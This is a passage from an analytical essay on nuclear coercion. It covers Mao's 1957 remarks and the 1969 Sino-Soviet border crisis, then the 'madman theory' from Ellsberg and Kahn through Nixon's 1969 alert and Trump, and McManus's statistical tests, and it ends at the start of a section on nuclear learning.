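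Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, told a more alarming story in memoirs published thirty years after the event. He wrote that during the 1958 Taiwan crisis, Mao had proposed letting American troops advance deep into China so that the Soviet Union could destroy them with nuclear weapons. Chinese officials denied it. A Soviet letter of September 1958 also describes Gromyko's visit differently. It reports that Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Gromyko that Beijing expected the Soviet Union to issue a warning and stay out of the war if the Americans used only tactical nuclear weapons against China. Mao may have said something more extreme than Zhou did, but Gromyko's account is too doubtful to use as evidence of what Mao wanted.

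### Three ways to read the remarks

Mao may have meant what he said. If he thought a devastated but socialist world was nearly as good as the status quo, he would have run a high risk of nuclear war for a modest gain, and nuclear threats would rarely have moved him. Even then, he might not have started a world war, because he thought socialism would eventually win without one. So the absence of a Chinese attack on the United States is weak evidence of whether he was indifferent to losses. A better test is whether he backed down when he believed a nuclear attack was likely.

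The remarks may instead have been a bluff. China had no nuclear weapons in 1957 ("we just have grenades", Mao told the meeting) and depended on a Soviet ally that might not risk its own cities. A state in that position can try to make a nuclear threat look useless by claiming it can survive an attack. If Mao was bluffing, we would expect him to have talked boldly but acted carefully, and to have backed down once he took a threat seriously.

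A third possibility is that Mao was reassuring his communist allies, some of whom he thought too impressed by American power, that they could stand up to American threats. This fits his description of reactionaries as "paper tigers", which is also in the edited speech. In it, he said that communists should despise their enemies in strategy but take each one seriously in tactics, just as a man confident of finishing a banquet still eats it one mouthful at a time. If this reading is right, we would expect Mao to have urged others to resist while avoiding a direct fight with the Americans himself.

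China's later conduct can count against the view that Mao was indifferent to nuclear war, but it cannot easily show whether he was bluffing or reassuring his allies, since either would have led to nearly the same conduct. His audience is better evidence. A bluff has to reach the enemy, but Mao spoke at a closed meeting, and China published the passage only in 1963. Reassurance therefore fits the Moscow speech best, though he may also have believed much of what he said. If he meant to reassure his allies, it went badly. Khrushchev recalled the Czechoslovak leader Antonín Novotný complaining afterwards that his country had only 12 million people and would lose all of them.

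### How Moscow and Washington took him

In July 1963, when the Soviet and Chinese parties were openly competing to lead the communist movement, the Soviet party accused China's leaders of being ready to sacrifice hundreds of millions of lives. China replied that September by publishing its own text of the passage. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's successor, raised the speech again in June 1969. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson, 2010), a history of that year's crisis, quotes him as saying that Mao had spoken with "startling lightness and cynicism" about the possible destruction of half of mankind. By then Soviet leaders had a propaganda interest in making Mao sound mad, but they also had some reason to wonder whether he was, since Chinese troops had recently attacked theirs.

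President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb too. In August 1963 he said publicly that China's government was determined to use war to achieve its ultimate success. A few weeks earlier he had told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. According to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001), the Soviet Union would go no further than the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground.

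American planners kept studying the problem without Soviet help. The Joint Chiefs of Staff examined an air attack on the nuclear sites with conventional bombs, and other officials considered sabotage and raids by Taiwanese commandos. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the balance of power, and he thought China's leaders would be as cautious with it as they had usually been when they risked war with the United States. Bombing might delay the programme by only a few years while causing serious political damage. On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, but they were still willing to consider striking the sites if war with China broke out for some other reason. China tested its first bomb a month later.

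Robert Johnson judged China's leaders by their conduct, while the others gave more weight to the leaders' statements and ideology. The evidence available to him by 1964 already supported his approach.

### Taiwan, the pledge and the small arsenal

Mao had challenged the United States twice over islands that Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast. Chinese guns began shelling Quemoy in September 1954. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets, just as the United States would use a bullet. In April Zhou offered talks while speaking to Asian and African governments, and the shelling soon died down. The threat may have influenced the offer, but so may Soviet caution and China's wish to impress those governments.

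Mao resumed heavy shelling of Quemoy in August 1958. When American warships began escorting supply convoys to the island, he tried to avoid killing Americans. He ordered his gunners to fire only at the Taiwanese vessels and not to shoot back even if the Americans fired on them. He told colleagues that he had not expected the shelling to cause such an uproar. By the end of October his forces were firing only on alternate days, on a schedule they had announced in advance.

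On the day of its first nuclear test, 16 October 1964, China promised not to be the first to use nuclear weapons at any time or under any circumstances. China gave up little by promising this, because it could not have won a nuclear exchange with either superpower, and nobody could check whether it would keep its word in a war.

The size of China's arsenal is somewhat better evidence. The CIA estimated around 1969 that China had fewer than ten medium-range missiles and a handful of bombers, according to Gerson. Narang and Sagan describe China as content throughout the Cold War with a minimal force for retaliation. A government that planned to fight and survive a nuclear war would have wanted many more weapons. But China may not have been able to build a large force, even if Mao wanted one. The country was poor, and the Cultural Revolution, the campaign of purges and mass violence he launched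 in 1966, disrupted most of its institutions.

### The ambush at Zhenbao

China and the Soviet Union were allies in 1957. A month before Mao's speech, the Soviet government agreed to give China a prototype atomic bomb, but it withdrew the offer in 1959. By the late 1960s the two governments were enemies, and large Soviet forces had moved up to the Chinese border. After the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968, it claimed a right to intervene in other socialist countries, and Chinese leaders feared that it might invade China next.

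Border guards had been brawling for years over uninhabited islands in the Ussuri River. In January 1968 a clash on one of them killed four Chinese. A year later Chinese commanders proposed an attack at Zhenbao, an island on the Chinese side of the main channel, and Mao approved the plan. The General Staff told the troops to strike suddenly, avoid getting entangled and bring back proof of what had happened.

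About 300 Chinese soldiers hid in foxholes on the island during the night of 1 March 1969. The next morning a smaller group marched across the ice in full view, shouting slogans. When Soviet guards came out to order them off, as they usually did, the front row of Chinese scattered and the row behind opened fire. Gerson puts the Soviet dead at 31. On 15 March the two sides fought over the island again for nine hours. The Soviets probably started this second battle, and they used at least 50 tanks and armoured vehicles, some 10,000 artillery rounds and a new rocket launcher. Mao reportedly told his army not to fight any more.

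Gerson concludes that Mao meant the ambush as a single, limited blow to discourage Soviet aggression. Soviet leaders instead saw that China would attack even when it was much weaker, and they could not tell what it might do next. Some may have thought that its new bomb had emboldened it. Gerson finds little sign that nuclear weapons influenced Mao's decision either way.

The fighting over Zhenbao counts against the view that fear of nuclear war prevents all fighting between nuclear states. It does not prove that Mao was unafraid of a nuclear attack, since he may have thought one extremely unlikely. The CIA's *The Evolution of Soviet Policy in the Sino-Soviet Border Dispute* (1970) judged that he had gambled on a small Soviet response or none. As he expected, the Soviet Union did not launch a large war over Zhenbao, but he was wrong to think that the matter would end there.

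### Threats that Mao dismissed

After the second battle, the Soviet government offered talks while hinting at nuclear war. When the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Mao on 21 March, the Chinese operator called him a "revisionist element" and refused to connect him. Soviet radio told Chinese listeners in Mandarin that Soviet nuclear rockets had practically unlimited range and that Mao had none. Officials in Moscow then denied making any threats.

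In a private memo in early April, Zhou told Mao that the Soviet moves were "an empty show of strength". In late May the Chinese government declared that no war, large, small or nuclear, could intimidate the Chinese people, and it demanded that Moscow first admit that the old border treaties were unequal. The declaration sounds like Mao in 1957, but Zhou gave a different reason for standing firm in his memo, that he did not expect an attack. As late as July, four senior marshals advised that a large war was unlikely in the near future.

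### The change in August

On 13 August Soviet troops with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, the western region where China had its nuclear test site. Five days later Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working as a diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The State Department thought he was probably just curious. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, disagreed and noted that the Soviets "would not ask such questions lightly", according to Burr.

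On 27 August CIA director Richard Helms told reporters that Moscow had been sounding out foreign communist governments about such a strike. Gerson treats this as the turning point. General talk on the radio about rockets had been easy to ignore, but a government that asked others how they would react to a particular attack might really be planning it. Also on 27 August, China's leaders set up a group under Zhou to prepare for air raids and evacuate people from the cities. The next day they ordered the border provinces to mobilise.

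The first of these orders probably came too early to be a response to Helms. Beijing was twelve hours ahead of Washington, and American newspapers printed his remarks on the 28th. Chinese leaders were already worried. Zhou had recently told a Pakistani visitor that he feared a pre-emptive attack, and that China would answer with a war without boundaries. The CIA study attributes their fear to the whole Soviet campaign of troop movements and warnings, along with reports from Chinese diplomats that foreign governments were taking the danger seriously. Helms's remarks may have strengthened that fear without causing it.

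China's leaders did not trust their few missiles to deter an attack. Mao had told an Australian communist in November 1968 that China was "in a sense" still a non-nuclear power. China's leaders instead threatened to drag the Soviet Union into an endless ground war against 700 million people. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, wrote that the prospect of millions of Chinese crossing the border terrified the Politburo, the Soviet party's ruling committee. Mao's old claim that bombs could not finish China off helped make this threat believable, because China could fight a people's war only if enough people survived the first attack.

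### Talks and false alarms

In September Kosygin again proposed a meeting, and after some days Mao agreed. Kosygin and Zhou met at Beijing airport on 11 September. Zhou said that China had enough to deal with at home and did not want war, but that it would treat an attack on its nuclear sites as war and fight to the end. On 7 October China publicly accepted formal border talks without its earlier preconditions, and it temporarily stopped probing the border.

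Gerson calls this a rare success for nuclear coercion, but the concession was small. China gave up no territory, and a final settlement took decades. Mao also had other reasons to want a quieter border, including the disorder inside China. Still, he had refused the same talks in the spring, and the biggest change since then was in his estimate of the danger. A leader with an ordinary fear of destruction would behave this way, while one who thought the aftermath of a nuclear attack nearly as good as the status quo would probably have held out longer.

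The fear persisted as the talks began to take shape. China's leaders had worried that Kosygin's plane might carry commandos, as Soviet planes had in Czechoslovakia. After he left, they noticed that he had never explicitly ruled out a nuclear strike and that no senior officials had met him on his return. They decided that his visit might have been a smokescreen. Then Victor Louis, a Soviet journalist with KGB connections, wrote in a London newspaper that Soviet nuclear weapons were aimed at China's nuclear sites and the world might learn of an attack only afterwards.

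Lin Biao, the defence minister and Mao's chosen successor, next expected an attack on 1 October, China's national holiday. He had obstacles placed on runways and proposed draining a reservoir near Beijing in case the Soviets bombed its dam. Zhou stopped him because the water would have flooded dozens of communities. When the day passed quietly, the leaders took the lack of an attack as a sign that one was still coming. They now expected it when the Soviet negotiators arrived, and feared that the negotiators' plane might carry nuclear weapons.

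Mao said that one atomic bomb could kill many of the leaders if they all stayed in Beijing. He went to Wuhan in central China, Lin went to Suzhou in the east, and other officials moved into shelters west of the capital. On 18 October Lin ordered China's nuclear missiles onto alert, the only time this is known to have happened. He issued the order without Mao's prior approval, though he insisted that only Mao could authorise a launch. The order included a type of missile that was not yet operational. The negotiators landed without incident, and talks opened on 20 October. President Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert the same month.

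Moscow was probably not about to attack. Shevchenko wrote that the defence minister, Andrei Grechko, had favoured using multi-megaton weapons to remove the Chinese threat for good. The CIA found no evidence that any member of the Politburo was recommending a strike. These accounts could both be true, because Grechko did not join the Politburo until 1973. Gerson also finds no sign that the leadership seriously considered a strike.

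Soviet threats had worked by making Mao fear for his government, but they also created a new danger. Soviet intelligence could have detected the Chinese alert and mistaken it for preparation to fire, which might have tempted Moscow to strike first. Gerson's study supports both the view that nuclear threats can restrain a leader like Mao and the view that they can frighten him into dangerous behaviour. The second effect does not require a defect in his values, because a leader who badly wants to survive may be the quickest to interpret an airport greeting as part of an attack.

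### What Mao's fear says about his words

Mao's conduct in 1969 is strong evidence that he was not completely indifferent to nuclear attack, but weaker evidence that he cared how many Chinese died. He fled to protect himself and his colleagues, and the Soviet threat that changed his behavior was mainly against China's nuclear sites. His government did order air-raid shelters for the cities, but it needed people to fight the war it was threatening. His record at home was worse than anything he said in the Moscow speech. The famine that followed his Great Leap Forward killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, and he kept to the policies that caused it long after he was warned of hunger.

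Mao may have meant part of what he said about losses and still been fairly easy to deter. A ruler can accept the deaths of millions of citizens for socialism but be unwilling to lose the party, army and weapons he hopes to achieve it with. Officials who read the speech as a statement of his preferences assumed that someone so careless with other people's lives would also be careless with his own power.

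Foreign leaders could not learn from Mao's remarks how likely he thought an attack was, and changes in that estimate affected his behaviour far more than any visible change in his values. He misjudged the reaction to his shelling in 1958, and again at Zhenbao. In both crises he became more careful once he saw the danger. The greater risk was that he would provoke an attack before he saw it, and his remarks about surviving nuclear war increased that risk by giving Soviet leaders a reason to think him reckless.

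## Pretending to be irrational: the madman theory

Mao's reputation for recklessness put him in more danger. Some American strategists nevertheless thought a leader could gain from such a reputation, and two American presidents have tried to acquire one. This idea, now called the madman theory, is that a leader who seems irrational can make threats that nobody would believe from a sensible person.

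### Ellsberg, Schelling and Kahn

On 26 March 1959, Daniel Ellsberg gave a public lecture in Boston called "The Political Uses of Madness". In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, the political scientist Roseanne McManus describes it as the first and most complete statement of the theory. Ellsberg imagined a blackmailer who makes a demand and threatens war if his victim refuses. The victim doubts the threat because the war would ruin both of them. Ellsberg argued that the blackmailer is more likely to succeed if he is "convincingly mad".

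A blackmailer can be mad in this sense by seeming so unpredictable that the victim sees at least a 1% chance of his doing anything. He can also be consistent but have strange payoffs. For example, he may not mind the costs of war, or may refuse to settle for less than total victory. Ellsberg thought Hitler had relied on seeming unpredictable when he sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and on his strange payoffs when he demanded the Sudetenland, a German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. In his lecture on blackmail two weeks earlier, Ellsberg had said that Hitler could frighten people in this way without pretending.

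Ellsberg later said that he had meant to warn Americans about how their enemies might behave, and had never expected the method to appeal to an American leader. Thomas Schelling similarly argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that many attributes of rationality are "strategic disabilities" in some conflicts. He later gave the example of mental patients who get their way by threatening to harm themselves, because the staff believe them.

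Herman Kahn called the idea the "rationality of irrationality". In *On Escalation* (1965) he illustrated it with the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Kahn wrote that a skilful player might get into the car drunk, put on very dark glasses and throw the steering wheel out of the window once he is up to speed. If the other driver sees this, he has to swerve. But Kahn added that the player has a problem if the other driver isn't watching, or has thrown out his own steering wheel.

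A leader who pretends to be mad therefore needs a rational opponent. The other driver has to notice and understand what has happened, want to live and still be able to steer. Raising the risk of war will not make an opponent back down if he would rather fight than give in.

### The target's choice in numbers

Suppose a state facing a demand values peace without concessions at 100, peace after conceding at 70 and war at 0. If it thinks refusing brings a 10% chance of war, refusing is worth 90, so it refuses. If the leader making the demand seems mad enough to raise that chance to 50%, refusing is worth only 50, so it concedes. The state will concede whenever it thinks the chance of war is above 30%.

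Ellsberg's blackmailer, who is 1% likely to do anything, could not get this concession. A 1% chance of war lowers the value of refusing only from 100 to 99, so the victim would give up only something it hardly valued. To win anything larger, the blackmailer has to seem much madder.

So far the target has assumed that conceding brings peace. But a leader who seems ready to start a ruinous war over a refusal may also seem ready to start one after getting what he asked for. If conceding still leaves a 40% chance of war, it is worth 42, less than the 50 that refusing is worth, so the target refuses again.

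| Chance of war if it refuses | Chance of war if it concedes | Value of refusing | Value of conceding | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0% | 90 | 70 | Refuses |
| 50% | 0% | 50 | 70 | Concedes |
| 50% | 40% | 50 | 42 | Refuses |
| 70% | 40% | 30 | 42 | Concedes |

Political scientists call this a commitment problem, meaning that the leader cannot credibly promise not to attack an opponent who gives in. Schelling pointed out that threats depend on such promises, since "One more step and I shoot" deters someone only if he believes he will not be shot if he stops. In the example, if refusing carries a 50% chance of war, the leader has to convince the target that conceding would bring the chance below about 29%.

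Becoming more frightening might solve his problem, as the last row of the table suggests, but a target that expects war whatever it does may consider attacking first. If it values a war fought at a time of its own choosing at 55, it prefers that war to both refusing and conceding in the third and fourth rows, so his act provokes the attack it was meant to make unnecessary.

A concession can also weaken the target in the next dispute. McManus and Andrew Kydd built a formal model in which a state can attack even after its opponent has met its demand. They found that a state that would suffer less from war may find it harder to coerce its opponent peacefully, because the opponent hesitates to give up anything it might need to defend itself later.

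### Advice to Strategic Command

In the 1990s the US Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, asked its Strategic Advisory Group how to deter regional powers armed with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A subcommittee under Ambassador Paul Robinson of Sandia National Laboratories presented its paper in April 1995, and the head of the command, Admiral Henry Chiles, said he was pleased with it. Hans Kristensen, who obtained the paper under the Freedom of Information Act, recounts this history in *SAG Study*. When the paper became public three years later, a command spokesman said that a contractor had prepared it (Government Executive, 1998).

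The Strategic Advisory Group's *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence* (1995) argued that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". It said that it could help if some elements seemed potentially "out of control", and that the United States should project a persona that might become "irrational and vindictive" if an enemy attacked its vital interests.

Much of their other advice limits this persona. They wanted the United States to say exactly which acts it meant to deter and to be vague only about how it would respond. They wanted the enemy to be afraid but not paralysed, and always to see a "door to salvation" if he changed course. In the numerical example, these measures are meant to keep war unlikely after a concession and make it more likely after a refusal.

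The advisers also claimed that deterrence had never strictly required rational adversaries. They cited Stalin, whom they thought hardly more rational than the regional leaders who worried Washington, and argued that irrational people feel fear too. That is true, but an enemy who freely chooses a way to save himself because the alternative is worse is comparing outcomes, which makes him instrumentally rational, whatever his temperament.

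The advisers' examples show that a government can be frightening without seeming mad. In February 1991 a reporter asked President Bush whether he might use weapons of mass destruction if Iraq used chemical weapons, and Bush said it was better never to say what he might be considering. That answer could worry people who thought he was perfectly sane. The advisers also admired a story that the Soviet Union had stopped kidnappings of its citizens in Lebanon by mutilating a militant leader's son. If the story is true, the cruelty was tied to a clear condition, and a calm, predictable government could have made the same threat just as effectively.

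Appearing vindictive can also undermine a government's promises. In the same month Robinson presented the work, the United States pledged not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The advisers thought the United States made problems for itself with such pledges. But Washington wanted these states to feel safe enough to do without the bomb, and they would have less reason to rely on its pledge if they thought Americans might break it in anger.

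### Nixon and the alert of October 1969

H. R. Haldeman, Richard Nixon's chief of staff, made the name "madman theory" famous in his 1978 memoir, *The Ends of Power*. He recalled Nixon saying that he wanted the North Vietnamese to believe he might do anything to end the war. Nixon's people would let slip that he was obsessed with communism, that they could not restrain him when he was angry, and that he had "his hand on the nuclear button". He predicted that Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, would be in Paris within two days, begging for peace. Nixon later denied that the conversation had taken place, according to the political scientist Daniel Drezner, in *Does the Madman Theory Actually Work?*

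Nixon's conduct in 1969 fits Haldeman's account. That summer he privately warned North Vietnam that he would take drastic measures if the peace talks had made no progress by 1 November. In October he secretly put American nuclear forces on alert for about two weeks, and towards the end of the month bombers carrying nuclear weapons flew patrols over Alaska. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the alert as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that he would do whatever was necessary to end the war.

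State Department historians with full access to the classified record found no definitive explanation for the 1969 nuclear alert, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery*. Nixon may have wanted to get the Soviet Union to put pressure on North Vietnam, or to deter a Soviet strike on China during the two countries' border crisis. Even General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained to the defence secretary afterwards that it was hard to measure the operation's success without knowing its objectives.

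The Soviet Union showed little reaction. On 27 October the CIA reported that it had seen no sign of acute Soviet concern and no mention of the alert in Soviet or Chinese media or diplomacy. The armed patrols began at about the time of this report, and Soviet leaders may have noticed more than they showed. Their ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had met Nixon a week earlier and told Moscow that Nixon seemed unable to control himself about Vietnam. Nixon had therefore made some impression, but Dobrynin attributed his apparent lack of control to a fear of sharing the fate of Lyndon Johnson, whose presidency the war had ruined.

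No concession on Vietnam followed. If Wheeler could not work out what the alert was for, Soviet leaders could hardly have known what they were supposed to do to end it. They had also watched Nixon for two decades, and Drezner quotes a Soviet official who said that Nixon "used to exaggerate his intentions regularly". They could not simply order North Vietnam to settle, because they were competing with China for influence there, and pressing North Vietnam to accept American terms would have given China an advantage.

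North Vietnam's leaders were also very hard to coerce. They had fought for decades to unite the country under their rule and had already suffered heavy losses from American bombing. If they valued peace without unification at only 10, instead of the 70 in the earlier example, they would have conceded only if they thought the ruinous war Nixon was hinting at was more than 90% likely. Nixon then let his deadline pass without taking the drastic measures, which gave them a reason to discount his next threat. The United States and North Vietnam did not sign a peace agreement until January 1973.

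The alert also showed how much a president's signal can change as others carry it out, so a president who pretends to have lost control may have less control than he thinks. Sagan and Suri found that military commanders resisted some orders, ignored others, and carried out others more vigorously because this suited their own organisations. Soviet intelligence would have seen what the commanders did rather than what Nixon intended.

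### Leaders with a reputation for madness

One failure proves little, since Nixon had a difficult target and may also have played the part badly. McManus's *Crazy like a Fox?*, published online in December 2019, was the first test of the theory on a large number of cases. She measured leaders' reputations for madness from how news reports described them, and separated strong reputations from slight ones. McManus (2020) then corrected an error in her measure of relative military power that had affected all the main results. The figures below are the corrected ones.

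She first examined general deterrence, meaning whether a leader's reputation discouraged other states from starting a militarized interstate dispute with him. Such a dispute, the standard unit in conflict data, is any threat, display or use of force by one state against another. She had 62,384 observations, each a pair of leaders in a particular year, and a dispute began in about 0.7% of them.

Other states were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had a reputation for madness. For a pair of states with the average 0.7% chance of a dispute, the statistical model implies that a strong reputation would raise the chance to about 6% and a slight one to about 1.1%. Both effects are statistically significant.

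Strong reputations appear in only about one observation in 200. Saddam Hussein is one of the two leaders in 12 of the 20 observations that influence this result most, so the result depends a good deal on him. But it remained when McManus left out quotations, when she used only non-American news sources and when she compared only closely matched cases.

Journalists may also call leaders mad because they are aggressive, and other states may be responding to the aggression rather than to the reputation. McManus controlled for how many disputes each leader had recently started, and used the leader's reputation from the year before. These controls help, but a leader can alarm his neighbours in many ways that do not count as starting a dispute.

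McManus then looked at 759 disputes that had already begun. In about 42% of them, the target responded with military action of its own. Targets were more likely to respond if the challenger had a strong reputation for madness, which is the opposite of what Nixon hoped for. The coefficient of 0.436 implies that the chance of a response would rise from the average of 42% to about 59%. But only about 14 of the 759 disputes had such a challenger. The effect also became statistically insignificant when McManus left out quotations or averaged reputations over five years, so it is much less certain than the result for general deterrence.

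She found that one group of challengers seemed to benefit: leaders who appeared only slightly mad and whose states held less than about 40% of the pair's combined military capabilities. Their targets were less likely to respond with force. The commitment problem could explain this, because a weak state is less able to come back with larger demands, so giving in to it is safer.

McManus concludes that the commitment problem may be the main reason a reputation for madness so often does harm. In support, she found that such a reputation hurt challengers more as they became stronger relative to their targets. The pattern was reversed in the corrected figures for general deterrence, where the reputation did most harm to leaders of weaker states, perhaps because their enemies had less to lose by attacking them.

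### Four kinds of perceived madness

In *Revisiting the Madman Theory*, McManus argues that the effect of seeming mad depends on the kind of madness the opponent perceives. A leader may have extreme preferences but pursue them rationally, or he may act on anger or delusion without weighing the consequences. His madness may also be part of his character or situational, meaning it is confined to one issue or appears only when someone provokes him. McManus illustrates each combination with a crisis.

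| | Extreme preferences | Acts without weighing consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Situational** | Helpful. Hitler over the Sudetenland, 1938 | Possibly helpful. Khrushchev over Berlin, 1958–59 |
| **Part of his character** | Harmful. Saddam Hussein against George W. Bush | Harmful. Muammar al-Qaddafi against Ronald Reagan |

In September 1938 the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, privately called Hitler "half mad". After meeting him, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen no signs of insanity, but he was certain that refusing to hand over the Sudetenland would mean war. Hitler assured him that the Sudetenland was his last territorial demand in Europe and that he did not want to rule people who were not German. Chamberlain may have exaggerated his trust in this promise to win over his colleagues, but the promise mattered to them because it meant that a concession might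 bring peace.

Hitler broke the promise six months later by occupying Prague. Britain then gave Poland a guarantee and declared war when he invaded that September. His threats were at least as believable in 1939 as in 1938, but he could no longer persuade anyone that giving in would satisfy him.

Khrushchev's case shows how the same behaviour can affect two opponents differently. In November 1958 he gave the Western powers six months before he would let East Germany cut off their access to West Berlin. American officials had described him for years as emotional and impetuous. The British government took the danger seriously enough to want an accommodation, while President Eisenhower thought retreating would gravely damage the American position and accepted some risk of war. Khrushchev dropped the ultimatum in September 1959. By then several American officials, including Vice-President Nixon,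 suspected that his temper was an act. Nixon had come to this conclusion on a visit to Moscow that July, and ten years later he tried a similar act on the Soviets.

George W. Bush called Saddam a madman and doubted that anyone could keep him "in a box". Officials who believed this had little reason to bargain with Saddam, which helps explain why letting weapons inspectors return in late 2002 did not prevent the invasion. Reagan called Qaddafi, the ruler of Libya, the "mad dog of the Middle East". Qaddafi's reputation nearly got him killed in 1986, when American aircraft bombed targets in Libya, including the barracks where he lived, after a terrorist attack on a Berlin discotheque. Yet incentives could influence him, and in the early 2000s he renounced terrorism and weapons of mass destruction.

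McManus chose these four crises to illustrate her argument, and much besides perceived madness affected how they ended. Britain dreaded another world war in 1938, and the United States was far stronger than Iraq or Libya. Her comparison of two American presidents is more instructive. Bill Clinton's administration thought it could contain Saddam, while Bush's officials concluded that he would never be satisfied. A leader who acts mad cannot control what kind of madman his opponents see, so they may decide that he is mad about everything when he wants to seem mad only about one island.

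### The cost at home

Schwartz (2023), in *Madman or Mad Genius?*, found clearer support for the theory than most earlier researchers had. He ran five survey experiments and concluded that seeming mad gives a leader limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significantly hurts the leader at home. Schwartz chose which leader his respondents read about, which avoids the problem that aggressive leaders both start disputes and get called mad. But survey respondents may be more or less willing to give in than a government would be.

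The political damage at home can weaken the threat. If a president looks unhinged, his opponents abroad may expect his legislature, his generals or the voters to stop him, so they have less reason to concede. A personalist ruler escapes most of this damage, which makes his threats more believable, but nobody at home can hold him to a promise of peace.

### Trump's unpredictability

Donald Trump has been much more open about the method than Nixon was. In 2016 he told the *New York Times* that the United States needed unpredictability. In October 2024 he told editors of the *Wall Street Journal* that he would not have to use force to prevent a Chinese blockade of Taiwan, because China's leader, Xi Jinping, respected him and knew he was crazy.

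Drezner reviewed the results of Trump's first term shortly before the second began. In 2017 Trump told his trade negotiator to warn the South Koreans that he was "so crazy he could pull out any minute" from the two countries' trade agreement. South Korea accepted minor changes to it. Trump also threatened North Korea with "fire and fury". He later met Kim Jong Un three times and got a brief pause in missile tests, but little else. Trump says his approach brought Kim to the table. Kim may have come anyway, since he could negotiate from a stronger position after announcing that his nuclear force was complete.

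Drezner thought Trump's madman act had worked better on allies than on adversaries. He expected it to fail in a second term because foreign leaders now knew Trump's habits, Trump kept talking about the strategy, and few leaders would trust him to keep his word if they gave in.

The strongest evidence against Drezner comes from allies. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to raise their defence-related spending to 5% of national income by 2035, after Trump had repeatedly cast doubt on whether he would defend countries that spent too little. He probably deserves some of the credit, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already frightened these governments into spending more. Some of them may also want stronger forces so they depend less on the United States, in which case his threats will have reduced his influence in the long run.

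Iran was a harder test. Israel attacked it in June 2025, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet. On 18 June Trump said nobody knew what he was going to do, and the next day his spokeswoman said he would decide within two weeks. American bombers struck three days later. Trump's unpredictability may have helped him surprise the Iranians, but coercion works only if the opponent expects an attack and thinks he can avoid it. Taking part in talks had also failed to protect Iran's leaders, which gave them less reason to make concessions in the future.

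The political scientist Andrew Latham argued in *Trump's erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition* (January 2026) that the madman strategy suited the Cold War because information was scarce, Soviet leaders feared miscalculation, and the American government normally looked orderly. He argued that everyone can now discuss a threat within minutes, and that rivals have come to expect erratic behaviour from Washington. He found that Trump's threats over Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, had strained NATO without winning compliance, and that India had responded to tariff threats by strengthening its ties with China.

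Latham is more convincing about the present than about the past. He suggests that Nixon's alert reinforced Soviet caution, but the CIA saw little sign of this at the time. He considers the scarcity of information an advantage, but it also hid what Nixon wanted. Latham thinks the United States' long-standing refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan is a form of uncertainty that still works. This policy is closer to the elder Bush's answer in 1991 than to the madman theory, because China can take the risk seriously while believing the president is sane.

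By late March 2026 the United States was at war with Iran, and Iran was charging a toll on oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz. Trump's threats had failed to get him what he wanted from Iran without a war. Iran's leaders may not have believed the threats, or they may have believed them but expected an attack even if they gave in. Outsiders cannot yet tell which, and the remedies differ. A leader needs to look more dangerous if his threats are not believed, but more reliable if his opponent doubts that giving in will prevent an attack.

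The Institute for Public Accuracy's *"Madman Theory" in War* summarises a recent article by Thomas Reifer, who fears that several world leaders are now deliberately acting mad. If they are, each is counting on the others to be sane enough to back down. Drezner worries instead that if Trump cannot convince anyone that he is mad, he can prove it only by carrying out one of his most outlandish threats.

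## Whether leaders become cautious once they have nuclear weapons

Leaders who try to look mad hope to get more from their nuclear weapons than protection against attack. Many scholars expect that hope to fade as a state gets used to having the weapons. They call this nuclear learning, which means that experience of having nuclear weapons changes how a leader or state behaves. If it happens reliably, a reckless new owner is a temporary danger, and other governments mainly need to get through the first few years without a war.

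People who say that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious may mean that owning them is enough, that caution comes with experience, or that it comes only after a bad scare, and these claims predict different behaviour.

| What makes the owner cautious | Soon after acquisition | After quiet years | After a frightening crisis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owning the bomb | Fewer disputes than before | Little further change | Little further change |
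| Experience | As many disputes as before, or more | Gradual decline | Gradual decline continues |
| Fear | As many disputes as before, or more | No decline | Sharp, lasting drop |

Waltz argued that nobody has to be clever to fear losing everything, which implies that leaders should become cautious as soon as they have nuclear weapons. But he also wanted the weapons to spread slowly so that states had time to learn to live with them. These claims could all be wrong, since a state that no longer fears invasion may become bolder and stay that way.

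### Fear and a sense of control

Cohen (2015), in *Fear and Learning in Tehran*, argues that fear makes leaders cautious. He starts from experiments in which people who had just seen frightening images, such as snakes or the September 11 attacks, took fewer risks than people who had not. Fear changes people's choices much less if they think they have either no control over the danger or complete control over it.

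Cohen argues that a leader in a nuclear crisis is between these extremes, because he can make war less likely by backing down but cannot be sure of preventing it. A leader who has come to expect nuclear war within hours or days will afterwards avoid anything that might bring him back to that point, including land grabs, ultimatums and small uses of force. Cohen thinks a leader has to live through such a crisis to become this cautious, and that reading about earlier ones does not have the same effect.

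The laboratory experiments are weak evidence for this conclusion because they measured choices people made soon after a mild fright, while Cohen's argument requires an effect that lasts for years and changes a country's foreign policy. He expects fear to affect leaders more strongly than students because leaders face a real danger. That is plausible, but leaders also have advisers, rivals and plenty of time to reason themselves out of their fear.

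### Khrushchev from Suez to Cuba

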